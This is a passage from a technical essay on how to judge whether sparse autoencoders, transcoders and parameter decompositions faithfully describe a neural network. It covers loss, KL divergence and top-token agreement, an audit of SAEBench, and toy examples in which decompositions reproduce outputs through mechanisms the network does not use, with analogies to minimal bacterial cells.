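$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

In the example it is $0.4\ln 4 + 0.1\ln\tfrac14$, or about 0.42 nats.

A splice may improve some predictions by accident, so changes in loss at different positions can cancel in the average. A splice can even lower the average loss, as one did at an attention output in Gemma-7B. KL divergence is never negative, so its average is above zero whenever the splice changes the network's predictions, even if the loss falls.

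If the test text is sampled from the original network's own probabilities, the expected increase in loss at each position is $\sum_v p(v)\,[\ln p(v) - \ln q(v)]$, which is the KL divergence. On human text the two measures differ, because the network's probabilities don't match how people write.

Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both networks rank the same token first. It can reveal changes that barely affect the other two measures. If the original gives two tokens 51 and 49 per cent and the splice reverses them, the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but a network that always outputs its most probable token now outputs a different one. However, agreement is unaffected by any change that leaves the same token ranked first. The networks in the wine example agree, and they would still agree if the splice cut the probability of "wine" from 95 to 50 per cent.

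| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss | The probability of the token that came next | Changes among the other tokens, and harm that improvements elsewhere cancel |
| KL divergence | The probabilities of all tokens | Whether the predictions became better or worse |
| Top-token agreement | The most probable token | Changes in confidence, and changes among lower-ranked tokens |

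These measures do not solve the problem of rare abilities, because researchers average them over positions too. Losing the ability in the example would add at most about 0.0005 nats to the average KL divergence and lower agreement by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Is the full distribution the right target?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a decomposition should reproduce all of the network's probabilities. Those who think it should argue that the network computed all of them, including the wrong ones. If the network confidently gives a wrong answer and the spliced network confidently gives a different wrong answer, the loss may hardly change even though the decomposition has failed to capture the mistake. That mistake may be what the researcher wanted to explain.

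However, some of the differences are probably noise. A network has to give some probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, and the exact split between two unlikely ones may not reflect any mechanism worth describing. If a splice makes the correct token much less probable, it has probably removed something useful that the network learned. A change among incorrect tokens is weaker evidence of that, and a decomposition that had to match all such details might use many of its features to represent noise.

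KL divergence weights each token by the probability that the original network gave it, so it can understate a serious change to tokens that the original network gave low probability. If a splice raises the probability of one absurd token from 0.01 per cent to 5 per cent and scales the other probabilities down, the KL divergence is only about 0.05 nats. If that happened at every position, a passage of 100 sampled tokens would almost certainly contain the absurd token.

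KL divergence seems the better choice for testing completeness, because a completeness claim is about what the network does, not only what it gets right. The test still needs a noise floor, a level below which differences don't matter. One candidate is the divergence between the original network and the same network run at slightly lower numerical precision, since few people would regard that as a different computation.

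### A match on half of the prompts

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported 50 per cent top-token agreement for their cross-layer transcoder, but the meaning of this figure depends heavily on how they chose the prompts. They took random short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. They set this limit to remove "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a word that could end in only one way. One passage ends "stay and work in her lab over the", and the next word is "summer".

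Removing easy tokens probably lowered the score, because a damaged network can still predict them correctly. If easy tokens made up half of ordinary text, and the replacement model matched the original on 95 per cent of them and 50 per cent of the rest, the same transcoder would give 72.5 per cent agreement on ordinary text and 50 per cent with the easy tokens removed.

The requirement that the original model be correct may have had the opposite effect. It excludes positions where the original was wrong, and the original was probably unsure at many of those, so a small disturbance would change its top token. The requirement also makes the result easier to interpret, because every match is a correct answer. On these prompts, the replacement model correctly predicted half of the tokens that the original got right.

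The figure also depends on what the transcoders receive as input. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a "clean-input" test, in which each replacement receives the signal from the intact network, from an "error-propagating" test, in which it receives a signal that earlier replacements have altered. If the replacements computed exactly what the MLPs compute, the two tests would give similar results. Ameisen and colleagues ran the error-propagating test, which is harder.

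*ReSAE* (2026) reports a result from the easier kind of test, in which every SAE reads clean activations. With a new type of SAE at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. Performance was worse when later SAEs read activations that contained the errors of earlier ones.

*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-layer transformer that predicts missing diagnoses in the medical histories of about 500,000 people. Replacing layer outputs with SAE reconstructions left the top prediction unchanged at over 98 per cent of the positions tested. This is much higher than 50 per cent, but the test is much less demanding because the network is small and its original layers still do the computing. The score could also hide a medically important failure, because rare diseases account for few of the positions.

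### Answering questions and writing text

Small changes in average loss are hard to translate into changes in what a network can do. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that splicing one SAE or transcoder into various models raised the loss by between 0.43 and 1.60 per cent. For standard transcoders in the small model Pythia-160M, the increase was 1.23 to 1.46 per cent. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes a similar splice in the same model as raising the loss to that of a version trained on only 25 per cent of the data, which sounds much worse. Neither figure shows which abilities were affected.

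A more direct approach is to give the spliced network a task. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Line of Sight* with LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They trained SAEs at five layers on a mixture of image tokens and text tokens from captions. On captions held out from training, loss recovered was roughly as good as in work on text-only models.

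Rajaram and colleagues then tested the spliced model on three sets of questions about images. When the SAE replaced the signal only at image tokens, accuracy fell slightly. When it replaced the signal at all tokens, accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing, and the model didn't give coherent answers. The good loss score was accurate for captions but did not reveal this failure. They think it probably happened because the SAEs were trained on captions and simple instructions, while the test used complex multiple-choice questions.

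Another of their experiments casts some doubt on the success at image tokens. They set the whole signal at those tokens to zero, one layer at a time, and rated the coherence of the model's description of the image. This severely reduced coherence in the early layers but had almost no effect after layer 12, apparently because the model had already moved the information it needed into the text tokens. Three of the five SAEs were at layers 16, 20 and 24. If zeroing the image tokens at those layers also has little effect on question answering, almost any reconstruction of them would have passed the test there.

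Writing text is a harder test for a spliced network than the usual loss test. In a loss test, the network predicts each token from the real text before it, so a wrong prediction at one position doesn't affect the next. When the network writes, it continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Suppose two networks agree on the top token 98.7 per cent of the time, the rate in one of the replacement models described earlier. If disagreements were independent, the networks would write the same 100 tokens 27 per cent of the time. The different text may be just as good, but agreement on single tokens doesn't show whether it is.

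*Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) studies a simpler intervention than decomposition, which sets some activations to zero to make networks more efficient. Keeping 8 of every 16 values preserved accuracy on multiple-choice questions very well, but performance fell by about 26 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model's written answers follow instructions. The suggested explanation is that a multiple-choice answer takes only one or a few tokens, while errors in a written answer build up over hundreds. A decomposition's reconstruction error also disturbs activations, so it could plausibly cause the same gap between the two kinds of test.

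Some decompositions pass tests that involve long answers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares ordinary language models with versions trained further to reason at length before answering. An adapter is a transcoder that learns only how this extra training changed the MLPs. With adapters added, the ordinary models produced long responses like those of the reasoning models and recovered a large fraction of the reasoning models' benchmark performance. This is good evidence that the adapters captured much of what the extra training changed. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the computation, because the ordinary models' MLPs were still running.

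A similar test is possible for image generators. *DifFRACT* compares whole images that the replacement model generated in four steps, so errors from one step could affect the next. Errors have far fewer chances to accumulate over four steps than over several hundred tokens.

### An audit of the standard benchmarks

Researchers who want more than a loss figure often use SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (ICML, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures of overall quality and concluded that researchers should stop using two.

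| Measure | What it tests | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a simple classifier can recognise a concept from a few SAE features | Follows true quality, but good SAEs all score near the maximum |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | The most reliable measure, though it struggles with similar SAEs |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a feature is active | Repeatable, but can't separate similar SAEs |
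| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter a fact about one thing without affecting related things | One of its scores separates similar SAEs |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category | Fails |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting features can remove a bias from a classifier | Fails |

In one of three checks on the measures, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Most scores barely changed, but for one version of TPP the typical variation was 23 per cent of the score.

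SAEs should generally improve as they train, but in another check, TPP scores fell during training for every SAE when the test deleted 50 or more features. SCR scores also fell for two of four SAEs at SCR's standard setting of ten deleted features.

For the remaining check, Chanin used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features to calculate how well each SAE had found them. At its standard setting, TPP had essentially no correlation with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the SCR test deleted 500 features, better SAEs tended to score worse.

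Even the sounder measures were poor at detecting small differences. Among four variants of one SAE design, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction isn't necessarily the best guide to quality, though. Chanin used the reconstruction scores as a reference without testing them against the artificial features, and points out that a perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Average loss is repeatable because it pools a great many predictions, but for the same reason it barely changes when a rare ability disappears.

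Shabalin and Piotrowski probed transcoders and their pruned MLPs for 1,500 two-word phrases, each rare in ordinary text. The pruned MLPs had the lower KL divergence, and their neurons scored 0.988 on average in the probing, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers then looked at the text that most strongly activated the neuron chosen for each phrase. The neuron was responding to the phrase in almost no cases, while the chosen transcoder feature was doing so for 75.6 per cent of the phrases. The decomposition with the better KL divergence therefore had almost no parts dedicated to these phrases, despite its high probing score.

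### A bacterium that grew but could not divide normally

Biologists had a similar experience with a minimal cell. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues described JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with 473 genes, in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (2016). They had started from a related bacterium with 901 genes and removed as many as they could while keeping the cells alive and growing at a workable rate. They wanted a cell so simple that they could find out what every gene does.

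The researchers deleted genes without replacing them, which is closer to removing pieces from a parameter decomposition than to splicing in a reconstruction. But they too judged the result mainly by one overall measure. The reduced set of genes was sufficient by that measure, because the population doubled about every three hours and formed colonies much like those of the parent strain.

*Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell* (Pelletier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compared JCVI-syn3.0 cells under a microscope with those of the parent strain, which are spheres about 400 nanometres across. Some JCVI-syn3.0 cells looked normal, but most of the material was in large irregular forms, some more than 25 times that width, and other cells grew into branching filaments. The cells had apparently lost control of their division, but the population could still grow, so growth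 measurements had not revealed the problem.

A strain with 19 of the deleted genes put back had a nearly normal shape. To find out which of the 19 mattered, the team first added a cluster of three genes that includes *ftsZ*, a well-known cell-division gene. They expected this to be enough, but it wasn't. They sorted the protein-coding genes among the 19 into eight clusters and found that no single cluster restored normal cells. Three clusters containing seven genes in total did, and deleting any one of the seven brought the defect back. JCVI, the institute that built the cell, describes the seven as "otherwise non-essential" because the population grows without them.

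A researcher trying to repair a decomposition could run into the same difficulty. If an ability depends on several missing features at once, adding each candidate feature on its own will not restore it, even if the candidates include all the missing features.

Whether a gene was necessary also depended on the other genes present. The strain with all 19 extra genes stayed nearly normal without the *ftsZ* cluster, while the strain with only the seven did not. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* notes that a different growth medium may also require a different set of genes. JCVI-syn3.0 lives in a rich broth that supplies many nutrients it can't make, much as a test text may never require some of a network's abilities.

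Although the cell worked, its builders didn't know the specific function of 149 of its 473 genes. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, they couldn't assign 79 of those even to a broad category. Seven genes restored normal division, but this didn't explain how division worked, because the roles of five of them were unknown. In a later count, about 15 per cent of the cell's 438 proteins still had no known function.

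## Passing the test with the wrong mechanism

We can assume that the minimal cell uses its genes for their ordinary functions. In other experiments, however, bacteria regained a lost ability through a gene that normally does something else. Similarly, a decomposition can pass a replacement test by reproducing the right outputs through steps that the original network never takes.

### Bacteria rescued by the wrong gene

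*E. coli* normally makes all the amino acids it needs, so it can grow on a simple mixture of salts and glucose. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* describes an earlier study of 62 strains that couldn't grow on this mixture because each had lost a gene needed for amino acid metabolism. A plasmid carrying the missing gene restored growth. In 11 of the strains, a plasmid carrying a different *E. coli* gene also restored it. The cells carried many copies of this plasmid, so they could make far more of the second gene's protein than usual.

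The second gene caused the recovery, but it may not do the first gene's job in a healthy cell. Its protein might carry out the missing reaction only weakly, which matters only when there is a lot of the protein, or it might open another route to the same product. An empty plasmid control wouldn't rule out either possibility, because it only tests whether the added gene caused the recovery.

Biologists at Princeton rescued *E. coli* with proteins that don't exist in nature. They made a library of about 1.5 million artificial genes, each for a protein of 102 amino acids. They designed the proteins to fold into a bundle of four helices, but not to do anything in particular. They then put the library into 27 strains that each lacked a gene needed for growth under the test conditions. Proteins from the library rescued four of the strains.

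One of the four strains lacked *serB*, the gene for an enzyme that completes the production of the amino acid serine. In 2016 the team reported that the artificial protein SynSerB restored this strain's growth by changing the regulation of another gene, rather than by acting as a crude version of the missing enzyme. They had sequenced the cells' RNA, which shows how active each gene is, and found that SynSerB made the cells produce much more of a natural protein called HisB. At high levels, HisB can promote the reaction that the missing enzyme normally carries out. A protein that rescued a second strain, which lacked the enzyme citrate synthase, also worked by changing regulation, in this case of an alternative metabolic pathway, rather than by acting as an enzyme.

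Measuring growth could not have distinguished these explanations, because the researchers had used growth to select the proteins. A search through 1.5 million candidates for anything that makes cells grow will find whatever works, regardless of mechanism. Training a decomposition is also a search, over millions of parameters, for anything that lowers the training loss. Unlike a cell, which can change the activity of its genes, the host network can't change its weights in response to a reconstruction. But the reconstruction can still produce the right output by a different mechanism.

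### One part for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case. Suppose a researcher makes up a separate simple piece of weights, $\theta_x$, for every input $x$ in a dataset. The researcher chooses each piece so that a network containing only that piece gives the original network's output on that input:

$$f(x \mid \theta_x) = f(x \mid \theta).$$

The researcher declares $\theta_x$ important for $x$ and unimportant for every other input. To make the pieces add up to the original weights, they add a final piece containing the remainder and declare it unimportant for every input.

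This decomposition is a lookup table. It reproduces every output in the dataset with one active piece at a time, so it gets a perfect replacement score and could hardly be sparser. But the researcher didn't need to look inside the network to make the active pieces, and they don't show how the network computes its outputs.

For example, suppose the network computes $2a + 3b$, so its weights are $(2, 3)$, and the dataset contains two inputs, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, with correct outputs 5 and 7. The first made-up piece can be $(5, 0)$, which gives 5 on the first input, and the second can be $(0, 7)$, which gives 7 on the second. The leftover piece is then $(-3, -4)$.

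| Input | Original output | Only the piece marked important | Both made-up pieces | All three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| (1, 2), a new input | 8 | No piece exists | 19 | 8 |

The first piece does not use $b$ and the second does not use $a$, yet each gives the right answer on its own input. If the second piece were irrelevant to the first input, leaving it in would not change the output, but the fourth column shows that it raises the output from 5 to 12. Bushnaq and colleagues use this weakness in the test to argue for a stricter one, in which the network has to work with any combination of the unimportant pieces present.

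Testing on held-out text would also expose a complete lookup table. In practice, a decomposition could hardly have enough pieces to be one. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, while just one of their evaluation batches contained 65,536 token positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that transcoders are much wider than the layers they replace and may perform computations that the original architecture can't represent, whereas any combination of the pieces from parameter decomposition is a possible set of weights for the original network. They consider this an advantage, and it does exclude some wrong mechanisms. But the lookup table has the same property, so the property doesn't guarantee the right mechanism.

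### A feature for a repeated data point

A decomposition with too few parts to memorise everything can still memorise a few common inputs. Held-out text may not reveal this, because common inputs recur there. Olah built a toy model to show how this happens. He stressed that the work was preliminary, but we know the toy model's true mechanism, so we can see exactly where the transcoder goes wrong.

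The original "network" takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one. It can do this exactly with two ReLU neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is 0.7, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0. If $x_i$ is −0.7, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7. No neuron depends on more than one number in the list. Each number in the training data lies between −1 and 1, and is usually zero when the density is low. A transcoder trained on this data learns the original neurons almost exactly.

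Olah then repeated one data point,

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots),$$

so that it made up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature of the form

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, this feature adds the first three numbers and subtracts 2. On $p$ the result is 1, so the feature correctly outputs the whole of $p$. If only one of the three numbers is nonzero, the result is negative and the feature outputs 0. The ordinary features for the first three numbers had also changed so that they no longer responded to $p$. A simplified version of the first of these features might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$, which is correct when $x_1$ is positive and the other two are zero, but gives 0 on $p$.

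The new feature is a false description of the network, which has no mechanism for recognising $p$. The transcoder learned it because of the sparsity penalty. The original mechanism needs three active neurons on $p$, and the new feature replaces them with one active feature. Since $p$ makes up 5 per cent of the data, this saves 0.1 active features per input on average. The new feature causes some errors on inputs where two or three of the same numbers happen to be large, but such inputs are rare if most numbers are zero.

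This also explains why Olah found, when he varied the settings, that such features need both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and that whether they form depends on the product of the two. Memorising a data point saves some penalty each time the point appears, so the total benefit is that saving multiplied by how often the point appears.

To detect the feature, Olah used a rough measure that subtracts a feature's largest contribution to any one of the three numbers from its contribution in the direction of $p$, and sets negative results to zero. A feature that outputs $(1, 1, 1)$ contributes $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ along $p$ and 1 to each number, so it scores 0.73. An ordinary feature that outputs only the first number contributes 0.58 along $p$ and 1 to that number, so it scores zero. Olah could use this measure only because he knew which point he had repeated.

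A wrong mechanism is harder to identify in a language model, because language models do memorise some texts, and a transcoder feature for a memorised text may be correct. A feature that responds to one famous passage therefore doesn't show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did. Splicing the transcoder into the model wouldn't show this either, since the output on the passage is right in both cases.

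### Two steps rebuilt as one

A cross-layer transcoder can go wrong in another way, because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 study, demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is +1 or −1, so there are 16 possible combinations. The network has two MLP layers, numbered 0 and 1, and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons that check for differences:

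$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, both pairs differ, so $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and $i = 1$. If $d$ changes to −1, the second pair matches, $h$ falls to 0, and so does $i$. The answer depends on an intermediate result that layer 0 computes and layer 1 reads.

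The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 combinations. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. Only eight of its features were ever active, all in layer 0, with about two active at a time. Four of them each detected one of the four combinations for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer in a single step. The other four detected cases in which one of the XORs is false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate results.

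The transcoder replaces a two-step calculation with a table of cases. Every output matches, so no replacement test on these inputs could find a fault. But someone who read the transcoder as a description of the network would conclude that layer 1 uses nothing computed in layer 0, and would wrongly predict the effect of cutting the connection. In the first example above, setting $e$ to 0 before layer 1 reads it changes the network's answer from 1 to 0. In the transcoder, the answer stays at 1 because the feature that writes it reads $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ directly.

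### How the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

According to the study, this happens because an active feature can write to additional layers with little or no extra penalty. Some cross-layer transcoders limit only the number of active features, so writing to more layers doesn't count against that limit. Others also penalise the size of what a feature writes, but they usually join its output directions for all layers into one long vector and penalise that vector's length. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of $N$ layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have lengths that add up to $N$. For 16 layers, these lengths are 4 and 16.

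This is useful when several layers strengthen the same signal, which is why cross-layer transcoders exist. But the sparsity penalty is just as low when the later layers compute something new from the earlier layers' results. Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty in the training objective depends on whether the intermediate steps are real.

The toy model is weaker evidence that sparsity forces the shortcut. A faithful decomposition could simply use the network's own five neurons. Over the 16 combinations, an average of one neuron is active in layer 0 and a quarter of a neuron in layer 1, which makes 1.25 in total, compared with about two in the trained transcoder. A well-chosen shortcut could equal this figure. It would keep the four neurons in layer 0 and replace the layer 1 neuron with four more features in layer 0, one for each true combination, such as

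$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3).$$

Only one of these four is active at a time, and only when the expression is true, so the average is again 1.25. If we count active features, the penalty is the same for the faithful decomposition and the best shortcut, and training produced a shortcut less sparse than either. The advantage from the $\sqrt{N}$ rule may have led training to a shortcut, but the example mainly shows that nothing in the objective prevents the error.

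The shortcut might also be impractical for a larger problem. The faithful version needs one neuron for the final AND, while the shortcut needs a feature for every combination of inputs that makes the AND true. Two XORs have four such combinations, and ten would have 1,024. The researchers acknowledge that these lookup tables may be infeasible in larger networks, which could force the transcoder to learn the intermediate steps. But a language model's transcoder has many spare features, and it only has to cover the combinations that are common in text.

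### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model well enough to repeat the toy experiment on one, so the researchers looked for side effects. If cross-layer transcoders move computation into early-layer features, early layers should have more active features than later ones.

The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text, 10,000 features per layer, and an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in every layer. The comparison is fair because both kinds were trained in the same way, with all layers trained together, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from the activations themselves.

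The Gemma-2-2B experiment used transcoders trained by others and traced which features contributed to the model's top output token on several dozen prompts. The cumulative contribution grew steadily with depth for the per-layer transcoders, whereas nearly all of it came from the first two layers for the cross-layer transcoder. This also fits the prediction, but the two kinds of transcoder came from different training projects, so other differences between them might explain part of the result.

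The choice of transcoder can change the explanation of a behaviour. The MIT licence, a standard text included with a lot of software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts the last word with near certainty. With per-layer transcoders, the researchers found one group of features that promotes forms of the word "sell" and another that recognises lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another such verb. On this account, the model mostly uses its general knowledge of grammar, and memorisation adds a correction. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb-list features. It connected the output mainly to early features that respond to particular tokens or are active on most inputs, which suggests that the model looks the phrase up.

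Some evidence suggests that the verb-list features correspond to something real. They were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers reversed the features' effect with modest strength, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar change worked on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. These interventions show that the features can influence verb forms in general, but not that the model needs them to complete the MIT licence. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder may be right in this case and that the per-layer transcoders may have added an intermediate step the model doesn't use.

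The most direct remedy would be to penalise the output to each layer separately, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs a penalty of $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. The researchers hadn't tested this. Another researcher tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how activity was spread across the layers. Restricting each feature to writing only to the next few layers would at least limit how many steps it can skip.

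### Directions that are nearly random

Toy examples show that a wrong decomposition can pass the test. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well SAEs do when they are prevented from learning much of what they are supposed to learn, and whether trained SAEs recover the true features in cases where those features are known.

For the second question, they made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at once. Then they trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as frequent as others. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest features on each input, found 43 per cent.

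The features found were almost all among the most frequent. In the test, the most frequent 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activations, so an SAE that represents those well and approximates the rest can explain most of the variance and score well despite finding so few features.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. When the researchers made all features equally common, three of the SAEs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, though one of them had only 3 directions out of 3,200 that closely matched a true feature. The fourth kind of SAE recovered 99.9 per cent, so the task was possible. Evidently, a large set of wrong directions can approximate the signal fairly well when the SAE can use a different 20 for each input.

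These figures measure how well the SAE reproduces activations. The artificial data did not come from a network, so there was no network to splice the reconstructions into.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. A "frozen decoder" has fixed random output directions. A "frozen encoder" has fixed random input directions, so what each feature responds to is largely random. A "soft-frozen decoder" starts with random output directions, and training must keep each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The table gives results for one kind of SAE at the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features.

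| SAE | Explained variance | Recognising a concept from one feature | Editing a fact without affecting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The often-quoted comparison of 0.79 with 0.85 therefore describes activations, not the network's performance after a splice. The editing test does put altered reconstructions back into the network, but it measures the effect of the alterations. Korznikov and colleagues also ran ordinary splices and measured cross-entropy loss and KL divergence. The frozen decoders and encoders did modestly worse than fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder came close to fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type, and sometimes did better. This splice result bears most directly on replacement tests, but it is less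 striking than the headline result because ReLU SAEs are a weaker baseline than the newer designs.

The random versions didn't quite match the fully trained SAEs, which explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. The trained SAEs also did significantly better at recognising concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30. The gap in explained variance was wider in Llama-3-8B, where the random versions scored 0.71 and the trained ones 0.81.

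"Nearly random" also needs some qualification, because training can put a good deal of information into a soft-frozen direction. Such a direction can combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of a true feature perpendicular to it, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. This is compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' calculation that a random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space has practically no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of a given true feature. When the researchers required a similarity of 0.95 with the starting direction, which leaves room for only about 0.31 of a true feature, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68.

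A disabled copy of a gene should restore no growth, but a random dictionary sets a baseline well above zero. Only the margin over that baseline is evidence of meaningful features, and it was small on several tests. Korznikov and colleagues present this result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train the three restricted versions alongside it.

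### Exact reconstructions with different parts

Delisle and Tan proved that, for at least one simple kind of signal, even an exact reconstruction doesn't settle which parts are correct, so these problems can't be blamed on imperfect reconstruction alone. Copying the network's own coordinates had already given exact reconstructions, but with thousands of active features. The new result holds for SAEs limited to a few active features at a time.

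Suppose the signal always lies along a single direction $v$, so that $x = a v$ for some number $a$. The natural SAE has a feature that points along $v$. But choose any direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$, and any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, and define two features that point to either side of $v$:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u.$$

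If $a$ is positive and both features have strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $av$. Another pair of features handles negative values. Since $\theta$ can be any angle in the range, there are infinitely many exact solutions. If $\theta$ is 60 degrees and two SAEs use perpendicular choices of $u$, no feature in one has a similarity above 0.25 to any feature in the other. Yet both reconstruct the signal exactly, so the error term is zero and every replacement score is perfect.

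The two-feature solutions can also mislead a researcher who measures a feature's importance by removing it. At 60 degrees, removing either feature causes as much squared error as removing both, because the sideways part of the remaining feature no longer cancels. At larger angles, removing one causes more error than removing both. Each feature would look very important, although much of the error would come from how the SAE had split the signal.

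Real activations don't lie on a single line, but in many language models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 several times from different random starting points and found that the features that looked most important were less reproducible than features chosen at random. On average, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most harm had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

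A penalty on activation size fixed most of this. The two-feature solution needs a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$, which is always more than the $a$ that a single feature along $v$ needs, so the penalty favours the single feature. With a strong enough penalty, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent, so reconstruction alone gave no reason to prefer one set of SAEs over the other.

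Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are right. In Olah's toy model, a penalty on activations helps produce the false feature, and a second run on the same repeated data would presumably produce it again. The penalty selects one solution from many, but the network needn't work in the way that minimizes the penalty.

### Matching every layer and matching slopes

Olah's main reply to the worry about wrong mechanisms is that layer-by-layer training limits how far they can diverge from the real ones. The XOR example supports this for per-layer transcoders. When the researchers trained a per-layer transcoder on the same network, its layer 1 features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

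It also shows that matching every layer's output isn't sufficient. The cross-layer transcoder matched both layers perfectly, but its features could compute the second layer's output from the first layer's input. The per-layer transcoder found the real mechanism, but matching outputs didn't require it to. In this network the residual stream still carries $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ when layer 1 reads it, so four layer 1 features could have recognised the true combinations directly.

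Olah also proposed a stronger condition, which he calls Jacobian matching. A layer's Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives how much one output changes when one input changes slightly. At the repeated data point $p$, the slopes for the first three numbers in the absolute-value network and in the example feature with $\lambda = 1$ are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

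if the ordinary features are switched off there. In the original, a slight increase in the first number raises only the first output. In the transcoder, it raises all three. The two outputs are identical at $p$, but the slopes reveal that the transcoder gets there through a feature that mixes numbers the network treats separately.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between these tables to the training loss:

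$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2.$$

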